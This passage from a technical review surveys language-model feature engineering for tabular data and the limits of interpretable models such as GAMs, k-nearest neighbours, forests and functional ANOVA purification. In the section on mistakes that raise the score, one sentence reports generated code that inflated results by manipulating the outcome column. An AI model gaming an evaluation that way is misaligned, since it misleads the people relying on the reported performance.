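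On the remaining 27, they asked each language model to build features from a fixed list of operations and gave the features to LightGBM. Multiplication made up 32% of the operations GPT-4o-mini used, and five operations made up 94%. OpenFE, a search program without a language model, more often used operations such as ranking a value within a group, for example a borrower's debt among borrowers in the same region. Its features raised LightGBM's AUC by 0.6% on average. Those from GPT-4o-mini lowered it by 0.5% and those from Gemini 1.5 Flash by 1.2%, while two smaller models produced slight gains. The simple features may have helped so little because boosted trees can approximate sums and products without them. Küken and colleagues didn't test a linear model, for which such features might have been more useful.

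### Newer systems and how well their gains last

Researchers have since added more elaborate searches, including teams of agents in which one language model proposes features and another criticises them. In *LATTEArena*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 15 such methods into components and compared 24 combinations of these on 16 datasets. They used a random forest to evaluate each feature on validation data, then measured the benefit on test data, first for the random forest and then for AutoGluon.

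Much of the benefit seen on validation data disappeared on test data. In classification, the method with the largest validation gain raised accuracy by 3.55 percentage points on validation data but only 0.73 points on test data, and it lowered AutoGluon's accuracy by 0.32 points. Of the 22 versions in the main comparison, 14 made AutoGluon less accurate on average. Autofeat, an older program without a language model, gave AutoGluon the largest average gain in classification, 0.31 points, but it took about ten times as long as most of the newer methods and failed on regression. Gains shrank much less between validation and test data on datasets with more than 100,000 rows, because chance has less influence on a large validation set.

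The most impressive result came from a dataset of poker hands, where features written as code raised the random forest's accuracy from 74% to almost 100%. They did not improve AutoGluon's accuracy, presumably because it could already recognise the hands. With features such as "number of cards of the same rank", a short rule list would probably do as well as the random forest, because a short list of rules defines the hands.

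Other recent work is more favourable to language models. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026) reports that methods based on GPT-4o generally beat OpenFE and AutoGluon on 13 classification datasets. It also adds a way for people to say which proposed features they prefer. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026) combines a language model with symbolic regression, but its scores were mostly close to CAAFE's.

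None of the tests in CAAFE, Küken and colleagues' paper or LATTEArena included a GAM, and only CAAFE's included a linear model. They can't show whether a lender with a GAM would gain more from automated feature engineering than one with boosted trees. Most of the tests used language models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so stronger current models may propose better features.

Generated features vary in how easy they are to check. CAAFE's are short programs with a comment in English, so anyone who reads Python can see what they compute. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) objects that features from such systems are often hard for subject experts to interpret or validate. Even a clear comment can mislead. For a dataset about strep throat, CAAFE generated a feature for patients with both a fever and a runny nose, with a comment that these are common symptoms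 of respiratory infections, including strep. But doctors usually take a runny nose as a sign of a virus rather than strep. The feature could still improve predictions as evidence against strep, though a reader might infer from the comment that it is evidence for strep.

### Text in an additive model

Language models can also turn text into features. The usual white-box approach gives each word or phrase its own weight, but most phrases are too rare for this. In one collection of film reviews, 93% of the 147,426 three-word phrases appear only once. *Emb-GAM* uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to pieces of text so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, describe a later version, Aug-GAM:

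$$g(\mathrm{E}[Y]) = \beta_0 + w^{\top} \sum_i \phi(x_i)$$

Here $\phi(x_i)$ is the embedding of phrase $i$ and $w$ is one list of weights shared by all phrases. Because the model only adds, each phrase makes a fixed contribution, $w^{\top}\phi(x_i)$. The software calculates these contributions once and stores them in a dictionary. To classify a review, it looks up the phrases and adds their values, without using the language model again. It can also calculate a value for a phrase that never appeared in training.

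| Dataset | Separate weight per phrase | Aug-GAM | Fine-tuned BERT (black box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 85.0% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.0% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 82.8% | 86.9% | 92.4% |
| Emotions in tweets | 89.0% | 89.5% | 93.6% |

The embeddings came from BERT, a small language model that Singh and colleagues had fine-tuned on each dataset. Aug-GAM closed about half of the accuracy gap on the first three datasets, but very little of it on the tweets. Anyone can look up the value of "not good" and correct it if it is wrong, but the whole dictionary is too long to read, and nobody can explain why the language model placed two phrases close together.

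The same researchers used a language model to improve decision trees for text. When the tree splits on a phrase such as "not good", GPT-3 suggests up to 100 similar phrases, and the program drops any that make the split worse. The tree might then test whether a review contains "not good", "bad", "poor" or "dull". This is easier to check than an embedding because the whole list is visible.

### Mistakes that raise the score

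Nearly all of these methods judge features by how well they fit or predict the available data, and some bad features do very well by that standard. For example, a telephone marketing dataset includes the length of each call, which helps predict whether the customer signed up. But the bank learns the length only when the call is over, too late to decide whom to phone. Zhao and Welsch removed the column by hand. A program wouldn't have detected the problem from its scores, because the test rows contain the same column. Hao and colleagues found a cruder form of leakage, in which generated code inflated the results by manipulating the outcome column.

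Patterns that come from how the data was collected can also hold up in testing. The credit model built with SAFE adds 0.96 to the log-odds of bad credit for applicants in the group "no credits, all paid", which multiplies the odds by 2.6. It seems odd that people who had repaid everything would be a greater risk. The bank may have screened them differently, or the category may mix people who repaid all their loans with people who have no credit record. The coefficient shows the pattern clearly, but explaining it requires knowing how the bank collected the data.

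A feature can predict well and still be unacceptable. Hollmann and colleagues made up a dataset in which CAAFE had to predict from a first name whether someone was a doctor or a nurse. In the sample rows, all the doctors had typically male names. GPT-4 proposed the feature "name ends in a", with a comment about a possible gender bias in the two professions. If the full data had the same bias, the feature would pass validation. Hollmann and colleagues advise against using CAAFE on data with demographic information, or at least recommend great caution.

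Language models can also help with the review. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) found that language models can describe a fitted GAM, answer questions about it and point out suspicious patterns. A language model that reads "length of call" in a column description could well warn that the value is known too late to use for prediction, but it can't do so if the description is wrong or omits when staff enter the value. Before running generated code, CAAFE asks the user to confirm that it contains no dangerous actions or biases, so the user has to understand both the code and the data.

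## Why can flexible nonparametric models fail to be interpretable?

A flexible model learns curves and interactions from the raw columns, which avoids much of the work that people or programs would otherwise do to construct good features. Many such models are nonparametric. Unless their form is restricted, they have no short list of parameters to read, and the effect of any feature can depend on all the others. GAMs and decision trees are nonparametric too, but they stay readable if their form rules out enough of these complications. Even then, people can read a flexible GAM's curves correctly and still be misled.

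### Models made of their training data

The method k-nearest neighbours has no fitted weights at all. It finds the $k$ stored borrowers most similar to an applicant and averages their outcomes. Kernel regression averages the outcomes of all stored borrowers but gives more weight to similar ones:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}, \qquad K(x, x_i) = \prod_j \exp\left(-\frac{(x_j - x_{ij})^2}{2h_j^2}\right)$$

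The kernel $K$ measures how similar two borrowers are, and $h_j$ controls how quickly that similarity falls as they differ in feature $j$. Because $K$ multiplies one factor per feature, an applicant's other features determine which borrowers influence the prediction when the applicant's debt changes. The same change in debt can therefore affect each applicant's prediction differently.

A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, and calculates how probable different functions are given the data. For a numerical outcome measured from its average, the prediction is

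$$\hat f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i)$$

With 10,000 borrowers, the model has one weight $\alpha_i$ per borrower and none per feature. Each weight is proportional to the error the model still makes on that borrower, so the lender would learn nothing about the effect of debt or late payments by reading the weights.

All three methods depend on how the analyst measures similarity. Suppose an applicant has 45% debt, one late payment and a nine-year-old account. If the table of eight invented borrowers, A to H, gives account age in years, the nearest borrower by ordinary distance is F, who defaulted. If it gives account age in months, the nearest is C, who repaid. Analysts usually put the features on a common scale first, but they still have to choose that scale. *Rule-based Machine Learning Methods for Functional Prediction* adds that k-nearest neighbours cannot itself determine which features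 deserve more weight.

When there are many features, even the borrowers nearest to an applicant can be quite different from them. With ten independent, evenly spread features, a cube centred on the applicant that holds 1% of the borrowers spans 63% of each feature's range, because $0.63^{10} \approx 0.01$. A borrower in that cube can therefore differ from the applicant by almost a third of the range in every feature.

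### Forests and boosted trees

A random forest or boosted model with 500 trees of depth six has up to 32,000 leaf values and 31,500 tests. A single prediction uses up to 3,000 of those tests. Someone who checked one test per second would need up to 50 minutes to follow one applicant through the model, and would still not know what the model would predict if that applicant had a different level of debt.

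Seet and colleagues point out that each test in such an ensemble is still a simple threshold on one feature, as in a single tree. The ensemble is hard to interpret because of how the tests combine. An explainable boosting machine can merge its single-feature trees into one table per feature, but trees that mix ten features, each cut into 20 bins, would in general need a table with $20^{10}$ cells, or about ten trillion.

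The simple tests do make post-hoc explanation easier. According to Seet and colleagues, the TreeSHAP algorithm can efficiently calculate exact Shapley values for forests and boosted trees, while analysts have to approximate them for deep networks. But these values explain one prediction at a time. When Koike plotted them in *BAM* for a boosted model of survival on the Titanic, the same feature value often contributed quite differently to the predictions for different passengers. The plots didn't show which other features caused the difference.

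### Restrictions that make a model readable again

A Gaussian process becomes readable if the analyst adds the factors of the kernel instead of multiplying them. The prediction then splits into one curve per feature:

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j K_j(x_j, x_{ij}) = \sum_j f_j(x_j), \qquad f_j(x_j) = \sum_i \alpha_i K_j(x_j, x_{ij})$$

The model still has 10,000 weights, but it is now a GAM, and nobody needs to look at the weights because plots of the curves show everything it does. How easy a model is to read therefore depends less on its number of parameters than on how many features act together. Räz likewise attributes the readability of GAMs to additivity.

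Sparsity makes a model easier to interpret by leaving out most features or combinations. Software can't easily choose which to keep by trying every combination, since 700 features already form about 245,000 pairs. *SCAN* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes a neural network whose building blocks learn which features to use. Training pushes most of each block's weight onto a few features, and the program then sets the smallest weights to zero. The paper applies the network to 12,502 measurements of gene activity to predict how breast cancers respond to treatment. However, the network can still contain terms with three or more features, which are very hard to plot.

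If a model is smooth, someone who knows its prediction at 50% debt can guess roughly what it is at 51%. Monotonicity fixes the direction of an effect but not its size. If the lender requires that an extra late payment never lowers the predicted risk, everyone knows that this holds for every applicant, even if the model is a boosted ensemble with 32,000 leaves. A single tree must be kept small to be interpretable, because a very large tree is no easier to understand than a forest.

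### Are nearest neighbours interpretable?

Researchers disagree about k-nearest neighbours because its predictions are easy to justify but hard to attribute to features. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) argues in its favour that the neighbours are evidence anyone can inspect. A lender, for example, could tell a refused applicant that four of the five most similar past borrowers defaulted. Looking at the neighbours behind a mistake also often suggests better features or a better measure of distance.

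The applicant may then ask what about them made the difference. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) notes that this is hard to answer, although the reasoning by distance is easy to understand. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) counts the method as transparent under certain conditions. If $k$ is very large, nobody can work through a prediction by hand, and if the features or the distance are complicated, only the procedure remains transparent.

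Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, call the usual view that the method explains itself "overly simplistic", because neighbours with hundreds of features can be too complicated to compare. They studied what it takes to explain a prediction through features instead. One kind of explanation, a sufficient reason, is a set of the applicant's values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other values are. In a version of their example, the stored cases cover all eight combinations of three warning signs, and people defaulted only if they had the third sign and at least one of the others. For an applicant with no signs and $k = 1$, either the absence of the third sign or the absence of the first two is a sufficient reason for predicting no default.

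Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard. A fast method exists for finding the smallest change that would reverse a prediction when the model uses straight-line distance and a fixed $k$, but with yes-or-no features this problem is also NP-hard. In practice, Barceló and colleagues could compute explanations for $k = 1$ in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of rows. In one example, changing 13 of 784 pixels would turn a handwritten 4 into a 9.

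When the model uses three familiar features and five neighbours, the lender can reasonably treat each prediction as interpretable. But nobody can understand the model as a whole, because that would require knowing what it predicts for applicants who differ from all of the thousands of borrowers it stores.

### Curves too jagged to read, or too smooth to trust

A GAM's plots show exactly how it makes predictions, but people may still not understand the plots. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) notes that work on GAMs often assumes anyone can understand a one-feature function by plotting it, and that this assumption is sometimes too strong. Heat maps are even harder to understand, and the physicians in Münster removed all of them from their intensive-care model.

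Koike's 2026 paper on bivariate additive models (BAMs) makes this complaint about current GA2Ms. Their shape functions have irregular contours and sharp local fluctuations, so experts cannot compare them with what they know about the subject. In a BAM, every term is a single hill or valley over two features:

$$f_k(z) = a_k \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_k(z)^2\right)$$

Here $a_k$ is the height, which is negative for a valley, and $d_k(z)$ is the distance from the centre. The hill can be tilted and can be steeper on one side than the other. Training determines the two features for each term as well as the shape.

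A BAM of survival on the Titanic has three terms. One raises the chances of women in first class, one lowers those of adults in third class, and one raises those of women travelling without a spouse or siblings. For one passenger, the terms are 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. Adding these to the intercept of −0.010 gives log-odds of −1.92, or a 13% chance of survival.

Koike compared BAMs of 15 terms with EBMs on six datasets. On hourly bike rentals, where interactions are strong, the BAM's typical error was 66 rentals, compared with 100 for an EBM without feature pairs and 49 for one with pairs. With default settings, the EBM with pairs may use five pairs per feature, so for 13 features it can have 78 plots to read. On California house prices, the BAM's error was 7% higher than that of the EBM without pairs and 27% higher than that of the one with pairs. The BAM's result also depends on its random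 starting point, and a different one may lead to different pairs, so Koike trained each BAM ten times and kept the version that fitted the training data best.

Simple shapes can also hide real features of the data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted several GAMs to intensive-care records that included a measure of how well the lungs supply oxygen to the blood. Staff often skipped this measurement for healthier patients, and the missing values had been replaced with the average, 332. An EBM showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332, which would lead a careful analyst to the replaced values. A spline couldn't drop so sharply, and its curve was distorted from about 300 to 600.

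A jump in the curve can come from the method rather than the patients, and the plot alone can't show which. The EBM's curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225, perhaps because doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. But when Chang and colleagues replaced the outcomes with artificial ones that followed a smooth curve, the tree-based GAMs still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225.

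Neural additive models have a similar problem. Van Ness, Block and Udell (2024) found in *DNAMite* that many of them learn curves that are too smooth, while cutting features into bins makes the curves too jagged. Their model blends each bin with its neighbours, and a single setting controls how much, so the analyst still has to judge how smooth the true curves are likely to be.

### Curves that cancel each other out

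When two features are correlated, a linear model can divide the weight between them in many ways. GAMs have a broader version of this problem, called concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of functions $g_j$, not all zero, such that

$$c_0 + \sum_j g_j(x_j) = 0$$

for every row in the data. Anyone can add these functions to the model's curves without changing any prediction for those rows.

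Concurvity doesn't require correlated columns. Suppose $x_1$ is the change in a borrower's income since last year, with rises and falls equally likely, and $x_2$ is the size of that change in either direction. The two are uncorrelated, but $x_2 = |x_1|$. If the outcome equals $x_2$, all of these models predict it perfectly:

| Curve for $x_1$ | Curve for $x_2$ | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
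| 0 | $x_2$ | only $x_2$ matters |
| $\lvert x_1 \rvert$ | 0 | only $x_1$ matters |
| $-2\lvert x_1 \rvert$ | $3x_2$ | the two features have opposite effects |

Siems and colleagues propose penalising the average absolute correlation between the features' contributions during training. In a test with features related in this way, the penalty reduced the correlation between the two contributions from 0.92 to about zero, with little loss of accuracy. It also separated the daily and weekly patterns in a time series, which had been cancelling each other out.

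The penalty makes the curves easier to read, but not necessarily truer. When two features were identical, the penalty pushed the model to use one of them at random. When their correlation was 0.9, the model was more likely to use the feature that determined the outcome.

### Equally accurate GAMs that disagree

Different fitting methods can also produce GAMs that have similar accuracy and only slightly different predictions but lead to contradictory interpretations of the data. Chang and colleagues compared several methods on ten classification datasets. Four of the methods had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, about the same as boosted trees with interactions.

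The three GAMs below had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745 on the COMPAS records from Broward County, and the differences between them were smaller than the variation across repeated tests. The second model, the fused lasso, penalises differences between neighbouring values and so favours flat curves.

| GAM | AUC | Effect it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Spline | 0.743 | a strong effect of race, and a risk that rises steeply with length of stay |
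| Fused lasso | 0.742 | no effect of length of stay |
| Greedy EBM | 0.745 | almost no effect of race |

Chang and colleagues built a greedy variant of the EBM for comparison. At each step it uses the feature that reduces the error most. Features correlated with race can therefore absorb the effect of race, and someone who reads the plots may conclude that the data contain no racial pattern. The ordinary EBM, which uses each feature in turn, shows a clear effect.

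The greedy version also made worse predictions for some small groups. On census data about income, its loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". On the COMPAS data, its loss was 0.5% higher overall and 6% higher for Asian defendants, although there were only 31 of them.

Chang and colleagues therefore recommend tree-based GAMs that spread effects over many features. The concurvity penalty instead pushes models towards using one of several related features. A lender checking a model for racial bias should prefer the first approach, because a spread-out effect is more likely to be visible, but a lender who wants few curves to explain may prefer the second.

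When Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from known GAMs, no fitting method was best at recovering the true curves overall, because each did best on the kind of curve it produces. A sensible precaution is to fit GAMs by two or three very different methods and rely only on the patterns they share, although all the fits could be wrong in the same way.

### The functional ANOVA decomposition

Even a single fitted model can have contradictory plots once it contains interactions. The functional ANOVA decomposition makes this problem precise. It writes any function of $d$ features as a constant, a main effect for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on up to a term that uses all of them:

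$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots + f_{1 \dots d}(x_1, \dots, x_d)$$

A function of ten features can be decomposed into 1,024 terms, one for each subset of the features. A GAM has only the constant and the ten main effects, and a GA2M can add up to 45 pairwise interactions. A forest or kernel regression may need all 1,024 terms. Räz credits this decomposition with making MARS models readable, because an analyst can group the products of hinge functions by the features they use and plot the resulting curves and surfaces.

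Without further conditions, the terms aren't unique. Let $x_1$ be 1 for high debt and 0 otherwise, let $x_2$ be 1 for several late payments and 0 otherwise, and suppose that the score rises by 1 only for applicants with both. This can be written in two ways:

$$x_1 x_2 = (x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12) + \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac14$$

The left and right versions make identical predictions. On the left there are no main effects, so both curves are flat and all the variation in the predictions comes from the heat map. A reader would conclude that debt has no effect of its own. On the right, each curve rises by ½, and the heat map adds ¼ when the two features agree and subtracts ¼ when they differ.

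Park and colleagues give an example in which a main effect even changes sign:

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 = -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2 + 2)$$

GAMs that predict one of three or more outcomes have a similar problem, even without interactions. Each feature has a separate curve for each outcome, and adding the same function to all of a feature's curves leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) shows toy models whose curves all rise, all fall or oscillate, although in each model the probability of the first outcome rises and the other two fall.

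### Purification and what it assumes

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose a rule for choosing among the equivalent versions. An interaction should contain only what no smaller set of features can express. Their algorithm, purification, moves everything else out of the heat maps:

1. Take each row of a heat map, subtract its average and add that average to the curve of the feature that labels the rows.
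2. Do the same for the columns.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Subtract each curve's average and add it to the intercept.

In the lender's example, the heat map has a 1 for applicants with both high debt and several late payments, and 0 in the other three cells. If all four groups are equally common, the row averages are 0 for low debt and ½ for high debt, so the debt curve gains a slope of ½. The late-payment curve gains the same slope from the column averages. The heat map is left with an exclusive-or pattern, with ¼ for applicants who have both problems or neither and −¼ for those who have exactly one. If the score had instead risen for applicants with at least one problem, the purified heat map would have been the same with the signs reversed.

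Purification can greatly change how we interpret models of real data. Lengerich and colleagues boosted trees with at most two tests on each path, which gives a model with main effects and pairwise interactions. On the COMPAS data, many of the model's main effects had the opposite sign from those of other GAMs until purification made them agree. A heat map of California house prices originally put the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. After purification, it showed the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco.

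The averages depend on how common each combination of features is, so the analyst has to choose a distribution. If high debt and late payments are independent, but only 20% of borrowers have several late payments, the purified debt curve for the same model has a slope of 0.2 instead of 0.5, because debt matters only for those borrowers. Both slopes are correct, but they are averages over different populations. Lengerich and colleagues tried equal weights, the observed frequencies and a mixture of the two on the COMPAS data, and the main effects differed considerably in size.

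Observed frequencies are the natural weights for purification, but they are unreliable for rare combinations of feature values. The data must also contain enough different combinations for the result to be unique. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, work with continuous features whose joint density is never close to zero in their range. Income change and its absolute size violate that condition, since most combinations of the two are impossible. Purification wouldn't resolve their concurvity, because it moves effects from heat maps to curves, not between curves.

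EBMs and Van Ness and colleagues' model avoid much of the problem by fitting the curves first and the heat maps afterwards. In Lengerich and colleagues' intensive-care example, purification barely changed such a model's curve for age but did change its curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many interactions. Purified curves can also be more jagged than the originals, because irregularities that were hidden in the heat maps become visible.

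Whether a function contains an interaction also depends on the scale. The product $x_1x_2$ contains one, but its logarithm, $\log x_1 + \log x_2$, doesn't. Likewise, a logistic GAM without interactions in the log-odds still has them in the probabilities.

In principle, an analyst could purify a forest too. With ten features and trees of depth six, the result could have 847 terms besides the intercept, most of them too complicated to plot. Many of these terms may be small, since Ferrere and colleagues found that main effects and pairwise interactions often captured most of the variation in a model's predictions. The analyst could then plot only the ten main effects as curves and the 45 pairwise interactions as heat maps. But the forest would still use the other terms to make its predictions, so the plots would be a post-hoc explanation.
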